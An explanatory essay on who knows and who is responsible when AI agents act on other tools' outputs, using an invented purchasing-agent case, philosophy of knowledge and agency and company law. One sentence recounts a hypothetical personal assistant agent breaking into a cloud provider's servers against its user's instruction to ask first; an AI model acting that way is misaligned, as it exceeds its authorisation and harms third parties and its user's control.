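# Knowledge and responsibility when AI agents act on the outputs of other models and tools

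## What happens when an AI agent acts on another system's output?

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, usually by calling tools. A tool is software that does what the model cannot do by producing text alone, such as querying a database, running code or placing an order. There is no agreed definition of an agent, so *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, in pursuit of a goal that a user has set.

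Much of what an AI agent acts on comes from other systems. An agent may take a figure from a search tool, hand a document to a second agent for analysis, and send the result to another company's model for checking. Each of these systems is a component of a pipeline, in which later components act on the outputs of earlier ones. The components may belong to different companies, and a company that relies on another's component often cannot see how it works. If the pipeline causes harm, people will want to know who knew, or should have known, that an output was wrong, and who is responsible for the harm.

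### The purchasing example

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a purchasing agent that orders machine parts. Before ordering a part, the agent calls a document tool from vendor X, which reads the part's paperwork and reports that the part has a valid safety certificate. Checking models from vendors Y and Z review that report, and both pass it. The company's software blocks an order only if both checkers reject the report, so the order goes through.

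The certificate had expired. The agent received the expiry date in a field of the tool's response but did not use it. The parts failed and injured someone.

The blocking rule is weaker than it may look. Suppose each checker independently catches nine bad certificates in ten. Both object to only 81 of every 100 bad certificates, so 19 bad orders go through. A single checker with the power to block would have let through 10. A company might still choose the rule because it stops one over-cautious checker from holding up good orders.

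### How an agent calls a tool

A model cannot run a tool. It can only produce text, and ordinary software around it, here called the application, does the rest. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the process is a loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts.
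2. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The purchasing agent's model would name X's document tool and identify the certificate.
3. The application runs the tool, or passes the request to a server that does.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model produces another request or a final answer. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

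"Acting on an output" refers to the last two steps. The tool's result becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next request, and in the example that request calls the tool that places the order. The loop has no built-in stage at which anyone accepts the result as true. A company that wants one has to add it, as the purchasing company did with Y and Z. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the loop instead of the application, and they may run several searches and pass the results to the model before the application receives anything.

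Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to tools, defines the format of a tool's result. A result can contain readable text and structured data with labelled fields. It also has an error flag, which the server sets to true when, for instance, a request fails or an input is out of range. The flag covers only failures that the server has detected. If X's tool misreads a certificate and returns "valid", the result arrives with the flag set to false, as a correct result would.

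The standard's other check has the same limit. A tool provider may publish a schema for its outputs, and the application should then test each structured result against it. In the specification's example, a weather tool's temperature field must contain a number, so a wrong temperature passes as long as it is a number. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it uses "should" for this and "must" for many of its other rules.

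### What the agent does not receive

The model gets the tool's schema and the returned result, but never the tool's implementation. X's document tool might be a short script or a large language model with a badly written prompt, and the purchasing agent would receive the same kind of response from either. Unless X supplies them, the agent doesn't get any model weights, training data, prompts or record of how often the tool has been wrong.

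Delegation to a subagent, an agent to which another agent hands part of a task, works in much the same way, even inside one company's system. According to Anthropic's documentation on subagents, the parent agent by default sends a written prompt and receives only the subagent's final message. A subagent might read dozens of files and return a short summary, while its intermediate tool calls and their results stay out of the parent's conversation. The software keeps the subagent's transcript in a separate file, so a company can have a full record of work that the parent agent never received. The software also scans the final message for text that imitates control instructions, but this is a security measure and doesn't check whether the summary is accurate.

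The opacity between different companies' agents is deliberate. Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets one vendor's agent give work to another's. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* made "opaque execution" a guiding principle, so that agents could cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The current version keeps this principle. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the delegating side gets a card describing the other agent, a task number, the task's successive states and its output. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The agent that did the work is also the one that reports the task as "completed".

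Data can also be lost between a tool and the model. *Structured Content vs Content*, a 2026 survey of open-source applications that connect models to tools, found that in 10 of 19 cases the application forwarded only the readable text of a result and dropped the structured fields. In four others, it forwarded only the structured data when both were present. A companion survey of 22 tool servers, also titled *Structured Content vs Content*, found that data can be lost before the server sends a result. One search tool receives relevance scores from its underlying service but sends only titles, addresses and prose. Both surveys cover only open-source code, and the server survey chose its cases to show variety, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each practice is across the industry, but they do show that the losses occur in widely used software.

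Jim Beno's August 2026 bug report, *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, describes one such loss in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Beno wrote a small tool that put one random marker in the text of its result and a different one in the structured data, then had the model repeat every marker it could find. When the tool returned only structured data, all three models he tried received an empty result and no error message. Cursor's chat window still displayed the data in full, so anyone reading the screen would have assumed the model had it. A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed the fault.

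"The agent received the expiry date but did not use it" could describe two different situations. In one, the application received the date but forwarded only a one-line message that the certificate was valid, so the model never had the date. In the other, the date was in the model's input and the model requested the order anyway.

### The parties

Even this small pipeline involves many people and companies. IMDA convened more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, who sorted the parties into seven categories and drafted a working list of what each controls.

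| Party | What it controls | What it does not control | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, model design, safety tests, built-in limits | How others prompt, adapt and use the model | The developer of the model inside the purchasing agent; also Y and Z, if they trained their own models |
| Tool provider | How the tool works and who may call it | When an agent calls the tool, and for what purpose | Vendor X; also Y and Z, if they offer their checkers as tools |
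| Platform provider | Terms of use, security, the models and applications it hosts | What customers build on the platform | The company whose platform the agent's builder used |
| System provider | The agent's standing instructions, its sequence of steps, its choice of tools | How far the deployer relies on the outputs; the quality of the deployer's data | The firm that built the purchasing agent |
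| Deployer | Permissions, extra safeguards, human oversight, the uses to which it puts the agent | Design flaws in a system it bought; outages of other companies' tools | The purchasing company |
| User | The task, the context, any approvals assigned to that person | Design flaws and outages | The employee who set the agent its task |
| Affected third party | Very little, beyond seeking a remedy | Every decision in the AI supply chain | The injured person |

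These are archetypes, and one organisation can fill several of them. If the purchasing company built its own agent, it is both system provider and deployer. The working list also has a separate category for companies that supply or run the orchestration layer, the software that routes work between components and determines the next step. Someone chose the rule that only a double objection blocks an order, and that rule would be part of this layer. The parts supplier also belongs on the list, although it may use no AI, because the group's examples of possible third-party errors include giving wrong information to a business whose agent then relies on it.

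Control over a system and knowledge of how it is used tend to belong to parties at opposite ends of this chain. According to IMDA, a model developer can shape how the model behaves but knows little about where others will use it, while deployers and users know the use but have less control over the model. Similarly, in the example, Vendor X can change what its tool reports but may not know that an order for safety-critical parts depends on the answer. The purchasing company knows what the parts are for but cannot examine X's tool.

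### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI agents often slide between them.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the outcome. A common first test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If X's tool had reported the expiry, the agent would presumably not have ordered. The test gives an odder result for the checkers, Y and Z. If only one of them had objected, the order would still have gone through, so neither checker's pass decided the outcome by itself. If both had objected, the company's software would have blocked the order.

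To be morally responsible for something is to deserve praise or blame for it. This ordinarily depends on what a person knew or could have known, and on what they could do about it. A storm can cause an injury without being to blame for it, and on most views so can a document tool. The more usual candidates for blame are the people who built the tool, bought it or set the blocking rule.

Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law attaches a consequence to the outcome, typically a duty to pay compensation. A party can be liable without being to blame, or to blame without being liable. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even though nobody there was at fault. In negligence, a careless company may owe nothing because it had no legal duty of care toward the person it harmed. Which of the parties above would be liable for the failed parts depends on the contracts between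 them and on the legal system.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome to those entitled to an explanation, and bearing the consequences. The head of purchasing may have to account to the board for an order that no human placed, even without having caused the injury or deserving blame for it. An AI agent is poorly suited to this role. IMDA's paper takes the position that agents are not legal persons and that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable for harm, so the accountable party has to be found among the people and companies around them.

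The working group tested its ideas on a more dramatic invented case, in which a personal assistant agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers although its user has told it to ask before any high-impact action. In the purchasing example, by contrast, no component disobeys an instruction. The response contains a correct date, but the date has no effect on the order.

### Three questions about knowledge

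Someone at the purchasing company will almost certainly say that the agent "should have known". That phrase combines three questions, and the same evidence will not answer all of them.

*What did the agent have?* X's server included the expiry date in its response, and the company's application received it. Whether the model also received it depends on how the application handles structured fields. If "the agent" means the whole system, it had the date in either version of events, but if it means only the model, it may not have.

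Information can be in a model's input without affecting its output. One way to test whether the agent used the date it was given is to rerun the same step with a different date in the field and see whether the order changes. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, is weaker evidence because it may not reflect what caused the action. Anyone trying to reconstruct the step depends on the pipeline's auditability, which means whether it left enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened.

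A log alone cannot settle what the agent should have found out, because that depends on how much checking the situation called for. The question also covers facts that were never in the pipeline. For example, the body that issued the certificate might keep a public register, and the parts supplier can be reached by phone. One can also ask what Y and Z should have found out, or the company that chose the blocking rule, or vendor X, whose tool returned the word "valid" and a date that contradicted it in the same response.

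## Does an agent know what its tools and subagents know?

Whether the purchasing agent knew that the certificate had expired depends partly on what information it received and partly on what "know" means when applied to software. Chopra and White offered a definition for legal use in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005) and developed it in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011).

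### Four conditions for knowledge

The definition starts from ordinary speech. A stranger asks a man in the street whether he knows the time, and the man says "yes" while he is still reaching for his phone. Nobody would call that a lie, although he hasn't yet seen the time. The example comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, and it suggests that people credit each other with knowledge when the information is easy to reach and to use. Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, restates the book's definition. An artificial agent knows something, p, when it meets all four of these conditions, and not otherwise:

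1. What the agent is said to know, p, is true.
2. The agent has ready access to the information in p.
3. It can use that information to carry out its function.
4. It came by the information through a reliable process.

Chopra's example is the sentence "Amazon knows my shipping address". For this to be true, the address has to be correct, and the website must be able to find it without an impractically long search. How readily available the information is varies by degree, depending on where it is stored and how much computation it takes to retrieve or derive it. The site can use the address to get books to his door. The reliability condition is met because the code behind the order form was reasonably free of bugs, checked the data and copied it intact to the database. A correct address that ended up in his record by chance wouldn't count as knowledge.

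In the purchasing example the answer changes with the proposition.

| Condition | "The certificate has expired" | "The certificate is valid" | "X's tool reported the certificate as valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ready access | Yes, if the application passed the date to the model | Yes | Yes |
| Can use it | Depends on how one reads "can" | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable process | Depends on how well X's tool reads dates | Unknown | Yes, if the connection delivers results intact |

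If the report is false, nobody can know that the certificate is valid. The agent could know at most that X's tool reported it as valid. Even a true report might fall short of knowledge. If X's tool returned "valid" for every document, its reports on valid certificates would all be correct, but only by accident.

The expiry date is a harder case. Suppose first that the application dropped the structured field, so the date stayed in the application's memory and never reached the model. Whether the agent had ready access to the date then depends on whether the model could have retrieved the field. A subagent's transcript raises the same issue. A parent agent is somewhat like the man with the phone if it can open the transcript, and unlike him if it lacks permission. But the man also knows that his phone shows the time, while a parent agent may have no indication that the transcript contains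 anything it needs. The four conditions don't cover that difference.

Now suppose the model did receive the date. Something must still compare it with today's date to conclude "expired". How much of what an agent could work out should count as its knowledge? *Belief and Incompleteness*, a work on how to represent the beliefs of artificial agents, contains a dialogue in which two programs agree that, since they know the rules of chess, they must also know whether White can force a win. The conclusion is absurd, because no foreseeable computer could search the whole game. But comparing two dates takes almost no computation, so a failure to do it can't be excused on the same grounds.

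The remaining condition is about use. On a loose reading, the agent can use the date if it would answer correctly when asked whether the certificate was still in force. On a strict reading, the date has to affect the agent's work, and in the example it didn't. Chopra's wording supports both readings. The condition uses the word "can", which fits the loose one, but he explains that an agent demonstrates its knowledge through its functions, which fits the strict one. The phone example favours the loose reading, since the man hasn't looked yet. On that reading, the agent knew that the certificate had expired and ordered the part anyway, as a distracted clerk might.

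The reliability condition is also complicated, because the reliability belongs to X's tool rather than to X. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian notes that many recent theorists of knowledge, the "virtue reliabilists", want the reliability to be attributable in some sense to the knower. A purchasing agent that calls whatever tool its builder connected has done little to earn credit for the tool's accuracy.

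### Is "the agent knew" only shorthand?

A sceptic could accept all of this as a description of how a program is designed but deny that it has anything to do with knowledge. On this view, "the agent knew the date" is shorthand for where the date was stored and whether a particular piece of code read it.

Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, argues that the longer description is often unavailable. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the laws of motion to predict that a dropped phone will fall. From the design stance, we predict that a lighter will spark because someone designed it to. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess champion facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer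 that beat Garry Kasparov, can't calculate the state of its circuits and doesn't know how its software works, so the only practical way to choose a move is to think about what the machine is trying to do. A business dealing with another company's purchasing software is in the same position. Sartor concludes that the law should let people rely on the beliefs and intentions they reasonably attribute to software, as it already lets them rely on what a human contracting partner appears to mean.

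This shows that the ascriptions are useful, but the sceptic can reply that they are still only shorthand. Sartor takes the point seriously and distinguishes two views of what the ascriptions describe. If they only describe behaviour, two draughts programs that always make the same moves must have the same beliefs, even if one calculates its moves and the other looks them up in an enormous table. If they describe something inside the system, an internal state counts as a belief that some situation exists when the system adopts the state because of that situation and the state helps the system act as the situation requires. His example is the name that a customer types into a web shop's order form. The entry normally varies with who the customer is, and the shop deals with the customer accordingly. So the site "believes" that this is the customer's name, and someone who types a false one has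 deceived it. Sartor thinks the law can use both views.

Sartor's internal test gives a fairly clear result for the purchasing agent. The word "valid" in its input led it to behave as a valid certificate would warrant. If that word normally accompanies valid certificates, the agent falsely believed that the certificate was valid. The expiry date also varied with the certificate, but it did not make the agent behave as an expired certificate requires. By this test, then, the agent did not believe that the certificate had expired, even if the date was in its input. This result agrees with the strict reading of Chopra and White's use condition and conflicts with the loose one.

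Others reject such ascriptions. *Law and software agents* describes and then criticises a view of automated contracts on which only the user's assent counts and the software has no cognitive attributes. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. Gervais and Nay (2026) quote them as opponents in *The Phantom Agent*, and answer that intent in law has never been simply a report on someone's inner life. Courts infer it from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks legal ascriptions require a mind, but it doesn't help much with the expiry date, where the dispute is over what a particular piece of data did.

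The sceptic's case is strongest when someone can supply the longer description. If a programmer had made a mistake in a rule that compares dates, naming the bug would explain more than saying "the agent didn't know". A language model may contain no such rule, and Gervais and Nay stress that training makes current systems opaque even to their designers. Attributing beliefs to the system may then be the best way to predict what it will do, but this would have given the wrong prediction about the purchase, since a rational buyer who had seen the date would not have placed the order. Sartor allows for this by letting the observer also consider the system's known limitations. Someone investigating the order would still have to examine the inputs and the software.

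### Relying on another's word

People know most of what they know because someone told them, so dependence on X's tool can't by itself rule out knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes such reliance as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B need not have A's evidence, or even be able to understand it. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. He argues that people can know things by relying on what others know, unless we are willing to say that such work never produces knowledge.

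Two features of Hardwig's account matter for pipelines. First, B's reasons are reasons to trust A, and they add nothing to the case for p. A chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the example, if the checkers, Y and Z, saw only the word "valid", their approval added no evidence about the certificate, however many checkers the company hired. They could have caught the contradiction if they saw the whole response, because it included the date.

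The other feature is that B defers because B is worse placed to judge. Hardwig even claims that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself, since a layman who overrules a cardiologist will usually be wrong. This argument for deference has little force when the task is reading an expiry date, which takes no special training. The purchasing agent's model could probably have done it as well as X's tool, and the agent depended on X because of how someone had divided up the work.

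Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as a good enough reason to trust a speaker. David Hume thought that people believe witnesses because they have learned from experience that witnesses tend to be right. His followers hold that a hearer needs grounds for trust that don't depend on the speaker's own word. Critics object that hardly anyone, and certainly no child, has checked enough testimony to justify relying on it as much as everyone does. Thomas Reid thought that people may accept what others tell them unless something gives them reason to doubt it, and the usual objection to his followers is that this would let people be gullible.

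The two traditions disagree about a component whose reliability is unknown. A follower of Hume would say that the purchasing company had no right to believe X's report without independent evidence that the tool was accurate. A follower of Reid might let the company accept it, although it isn't obvious that this default trust should extend to software. Human speakers can usually answer for what they tell others, but perhaps nobody at X has ever looked at this output. The default also lapses when there is a warning sign, and the model had one if it received the date along with the word "valid". In that case, even Reid's view would no longer support the belief.

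### Trusting a process nobody can inspect

A document tool may be closer to an instrument than to a witness. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss scientific computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't have access to, and can't survey, all the steps that would justify its result. It is essentially opaque if, given human limits, no one could access and survey those steps. X's tool might be opaque only in the weaker sense. If it is a short script, an engineer at X could read it in an afternoon, and the purchasing company could read it too if X didn't keep it private.

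Durán and Formanek's answer to opacity is computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe a computation's results if the process that produced them is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its steps. Since the evidence of reliability can't come from inspecting the computation, it has to come from outside. They name four sources:

- verification and validation;
- robustness analysis;
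- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

A past record is therefore only part of the support. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a later extension of the theory to machine learning, states explicitly that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs in most cases and that a track record alone doesn't amount to this.

Durán's cautionary case is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It reportedly reached about 95% accuracy on more than 1,850 photographs. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't just overfitting. Durán objects that none of this justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. An output can be technically correct, meaning that it matches the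 label, without being a good reason to believe what the label says. X's tool could have a similar fault. It might be excellent at recognising genuine certificates and label them "valid" even if they have expired. A buyer could then learn nothing about expiry from its test score, however high.

Computational reliabilism was developed for researchers who can run validation studies and consult specialists. The purchasing company has far fewer ways to check its tool. It could test the tool on certificates whose status it already knows, or compare the tool's results for a clean scan and a bad photograph of the same certificate. The theory has the uncomfortable implication that, without such tests, a belief based on the tool is still justified if the tool is in fact reliable, but the company can't show that the belief is justified.

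An unannounced change to the tool makes this worse. Suppose X's tool has been wrong about 1% of certificates for a year, and X then replaces the model inside it with a cheaper one that is wrong about 10%. The year's record describes the old model, not the new one. A strict reliabilist may say that beliefs based on the tool lose their justification on the day of the change, although nothing looks different to the buyer. Someone who judges by the buyer's reasons would say the buyer is still reasonable, but unlucky. Durán requires reliable algorithms to be properly maintained as well as properly built, which makes X answerable for the change, but the buyer can't observe X's maintenance.

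Occasional checks would also be slow to reveal the change. If the company processes 50 certificates a week and compares one in every hundred with the issuer's register, it makes one check every two weeks. With a 10% error rate, finding the first error takes ten checks on average, or 20 weeks, and by then the tool will have misjudged about 100 certificates.

### Information that nobody puts together

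So far the date has sat in one place. Sometimes the fact that matters is spread over several components, and no single one has it. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a precise notion for this. For each component *i*, let $R_i$ be the set of situations that *i*'s information leaves open. Component *i* knows p if p holds in every situation in $R_i$. A group *G* has *distributed knowledge* of p if p holds in every situation that remains once all the members' information is pooled, that is, throughout

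$$\bigcap_{i \in G} R_i$$

Suppose that X's tool has read the expiry date, 31 March 2026, but has no clock. The ordering software has a clock, which shows 12 May 2026, but no access to the certificate. The tool's information leaves open that it is still February and the certificate is in force. The ordering software's information leaves open that the certificate runs until December. Together, the two dates rule out both possibilities and establish that the certificate expired six weeks ago. The pipeline therefore has distributed knowledge that the certificate has expired, but it still places the order because no component combines the dates.

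Distributed knowledge is far too broad an account of what a pipeline knows. It includes every logical consequence of the pooled information, however remote, so two chess programs that together have the rules would have distributed knowledge of whether White can force a win. It also fails Chopra and White's access and use conditions whenever no component can pool the information.

False reports create a further difficulty. In the standard logic, only truths count as known, so X's mistaken "valid" is never pooled. A real pipeline doesn't filter out false reports. If "valid" is pooled with the two dates, no situation fits all the information, so the intersection is empty and, by the definition, every statement holds throughout it. Pooling is therefore useful only once someone has decided what the software should do when a tool's verdict contradicts the tool's own data.

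### What a group knows through its members

When people say that an organisation knew something, they usually mean more than that the information existed somewhere inside it. It is still disputed whether such knowledge is anything beyond what the members know. *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (Kallestrup 2025) defends a version of deflationism, the view that a group's knowledge is made up of its members' knowledge. The simplest version, that a group knows whatever most of its members know, fails. A university can know that it has a budget deficit when only its senior managers know. And if every member of a tennis club happened to be a logic student who knew that the library was short of logic textbooks, it would be strange to say that the club knew this.

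Under Kallestrup's repair, a structured group knows p when enough of its operative members, those with authority to decide, know p in their role as members and make that knowledge available to the group. The tennis players know about the textbooks as students, not as club members, so the club doesn't know. If every member of the library committee knows about the shortage but keeps it secret, the committee doesn't know either.

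If the purchasing pipeline is treated as a group of this kind, X's tool fits the role criterion well, since its job is to read certificates. It also made the date available, at least to the application. But it has no authority over orders. The agent and the blocking rule decide those, and the date influenced neither. So on Kallestrup's view the pipeline probably didn't know that the certificate had expired, unless the agent counts as knowing on the loose reading of "can use". The comparison is also strained, because the members of his structured groups intend to act together for a common purpose, and it is hard to find anything like that in a document tool and two checkers from different vendors.

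His opponents, the inflationists, hold that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Sartor's description of an online business fits this view. The managers don't know the prices, the programmers don't know which contracts the software has made, and the software doesn't know why anyone changed its settings, yet the business as a whole can know the contents of a particular contract. Hardwig describes a chain of researchers in which each relies on what another has established and the last accepts the result. He suggests that if no individual knows the result, perhaps the community does.

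Neither case covers the expired certificate. Sartor ascribes knowledge to the business because it acts sensibly on the information spread across it, and in Hardwig's chain someone draws the conclusion. In the purchasing pipeline, nobody drew the conclusion and nothing acted on it. An inflationist could still credit the pipeline with knowing, but would need different grounds.

Kallestrup's account is easier to apply to the people around the pipeline. The company would have known if the head of purchasing had seen the expiry date while reviewing orders and raised it with the department, but not if a warehouse worker had happened to hear about the certificate from a friend at the parts supplier and told no one. Courts have their own rule, imputation, under which they can treat a company as knowing what an employee learned on the job even if the employee never passed it on.

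## When is the company behind the agent treated as knowing?

Suppose a human buyer doing the purchasing agent's job reads X's response, sees that the certificate has expired, orders the part anyway and tells nobody. A common-law court would usually impute the buyer's knowledge to the company, but if the buyer is software, it is unclear whether there is any knowledge to impute.

### What counts as knowing

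Someone who is aware of a fact has actual knowledge of it. The law ascribes constructive knowledge to people who weren't aware of a fact but had good reason to be. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) divides constructive knowledge into *reason to know* and *should know*, using the example of Dora, an estate agent selling a house. If Dora notices piles of sawdust around the foundations and recognises them as a sign of termites, she has reason to know of a likely infestation, even if she looks no further. If she never inspects the house, she doesn't have reason to know, but she should know if she had a duty to inspect.

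Wilful blindness is the deliberate avoidance of knowledge. English judges call it "blind-eye knowledge", after Lord Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to retreat. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, people who are aware of a high probability that a fact exists count as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A purchasing manager who suspected that X's tool ignored expiry dates, and told staff not to find out, is wilfully blind, while one who never thought about expiry dates is careless at most.

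Imputed knowledge is different in kind, because it starts in someone else's head.

### Imputation from a human agent

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, uses "principal" to mean the person or company for whom an agent acts. Courts treat the principal as knowing what the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties.

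In DeMott's main example, a collector named Isabella hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard discovers that Maisie has an unrecorded lien (a claim securing a debt) on the land. He keeps quiet because he will lose his commission if Isabella pulls out. Isabella still takes the land subject to the lien, just as if she had known about it.

Oliver Wendell Holmes based agency law on the fiction that principal and agent are one person, which could explain why the principal is treated as knowing what the agent knows. But the fiction doesn't explain why the agent normally isn't treated as knowing what the principal knows. Joseph Story's explanation was that agents have a duty to report what they learn and can be presumed to have done it. But courts impute the knowledge even if the principal proves that the agent said nothing, and even if the agent kept quiet on the principal's instructions.

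DeMott prefers an explanation based on control. Principals choose their agents, decide how to pay them and tell them what to report. Without imputation, a principal could arrange never to hear bad news, then keep the profits of a good deal and plead ignorance about a bad one. The rule is harsh on a principal who took every reasonable precaution. DeMott accepts this partly because a rule based on fault would be harder to apply.

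The adverse-interest exception applies when an agent has stopped acting for the principal. If the seller bribes Bernard to conceal the lien, a court won't impute his knowledge to Isabella. Bernard's commission doesn't trigger the exception, because Isabella created that incentive herself. Even if Bernard was bribed, a court may impute his knowledge to Isabella if someone dealt with him in good faith as her representative, or if she learns what he did and keeps the benefit.

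A principal can also be treated as knowing what a subagent knows. Under the Restatement, someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work is an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal, so a material fact that the subagent knows can be imputed to the principal. If this rule applied to AI subagents, the company could be treated as knowing material facts that a subagent's summary left out.

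### Why software doesn't fit

The rule doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because a legal agent must be a person. Both sides consent to an agency relationship, and the agent owes the principal duties and can be sued for breaching them. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. IMDA's working group discussed agency law only briefly before turning to contract and negligence.

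Treating software as an instrument works well when a human has the knowledge. In another of DeMott's examples, Isabella knows that her "Vermeer" is a forgery and lets an unsuspecting Bernard sell it as genuine. She can be liable for fraud without any imputation, just as if she had shown the buyer a catalogue that she knew was wrong. Likewise, if the head of purchasing knew that the certificate had expired and let the software order the part, the software's lack of that information would be no defence.

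The purchasing example has the opposite problem, because the date reached the company's software but no human saw it. If the software is only an instrument, like a filing cabinet, there is nobody whose knowledge the court could impute to the company.

DeMott's rationale arguably supports extending the rule to software. The purchasing company chose its agent and could decide which fields the model received and which warnings reached a person. A company that wanted to avoid bad news could configure its software to filter it out, without needing an employee's cooperation. Chopra and White proposed their conditions for an artificial agent's knowledge partly so that courts could attribute that knowledge to the agent's principal.

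Imputation is harder to keep within bounds when the agent is software. A human buyer notices a limited number of things, while software may take in thousands of fields a day. Limiting the rule to material facts helps, but the result still depends heavily on whether an agent "can use" information that it has never acted on. If it can, the company may be treated as knowing every material fact that its systems receive. But if the information must first affect the agent's work, the company can avoid imputation by running software that doesn't act on warnings.

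### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew through a trading program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker there, continuously offering to buy and sell. Quoine failed to update some security credentials, so its systems lost access to the outside market data they used for pricing. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when market data was missing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

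Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a party can escape a contract it entered by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. The traders on the losing side would never have agreed to such a price. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the program made the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

According to IMDA's account, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. B2C2's programmer had not known of the mistake, so the contracts were binding. The dissenting judge asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would have attributed the prices to a serious system error, and on that view the trades could be undone.

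IMDA calls it an open question whether the same analysis applies to AI agents, since the case concerned a deterministic program and a single doctrine of contract law. The majority's test makes sense for a program that carries out a human's rule, because a court can ask why someone chose the price of 10 bitcoin.

The purchasing agent's programmer could be the people who trained the model, the firm that wrote its standing instructions or the employee who set the blocking rule. None of them had this certificate in mind, so on the majority's test the company didn't know that the certificate had expired. The result would be the same for almost any choice that nobody foresaw, which would make unpredictable software legally safer for its owner than predictable software. IMDA raises a similar worry, that whoever controls an agent could disclaim liability because the agent behaved unexpectedly.

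A court could instead ask whether the builder knew that the model sometimes skipped date fields. That would be a better question, but a yes would show only that the builder knew of a risk that the agent would miss an expired certificate, not that the builder knew it had missed one.

The dissenting test doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw, so it still works for unforeseen choices. A reasonable buyer who saw X's whole response would have noticed the date. But it is unclear what this imaginary buyer should be assumed to see. If the application dropped the date and the buyer sees only the word "valid", nothing looks wrong. The test also becomes less certain as mistakes become less extreme. No trader pays 250 times the market rate on purpose, but an order at 1.3 times the usual price might be an error or a rush job. IMDA notes that judging automated contracts by what is "commercially reasonable"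 would make it harder for businesses to know whether their contracts will stand.

### Whose knowledge is the company's?

Even when only humans are involved, a court has to choose whose knowledge counts as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers, Koo and Ng, used their authority at Meridian to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required an investor to disclose a holding above 5%. Koo and Ng hid the purchase from their superiors, and Meridian argued that it couldn't disclose a holding it didn't know about.

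The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, ruled against Meridian. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that there is no company "as such" that could know or do anything, only rules about whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Some of these rules are in the company's constitution, and others are general principles such as agency. If neither gives a sensible answer for a particular law, the court has to make a special rule that suits the law's purpose. Prompt disclosure would be impossible to enforce if the duty to disclose began only when a company's board found out, so the knowledge of the people who bought the shares was enough. By the same reasoning, a company that authorises an employee to drive a lorry isn't automatically guilty of manslaughter if the employee kills someone by driving recklessly.

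The purchasing company may therefore "know" about the expired certificate under one law and not another. A court applying a statute on dangerous parts might decide that the law would be pointless if a company could avoid knowledge by automating its purchases, and could then count what the ordering software received as the company's knowledge. This would go beyond *Meridian*, which was about people, but the judge would be asking the same question about the law's purpose.

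Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can treat a company as knowing what its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank did not report the withdrawals, although it had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide work, and therefore knowledge, among their employees, and it saw no reason to let them escape a duty that way. The offence also required wilfulness, for which the court relied on employees' conduct and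 the bank's indifference to its reporting duties.

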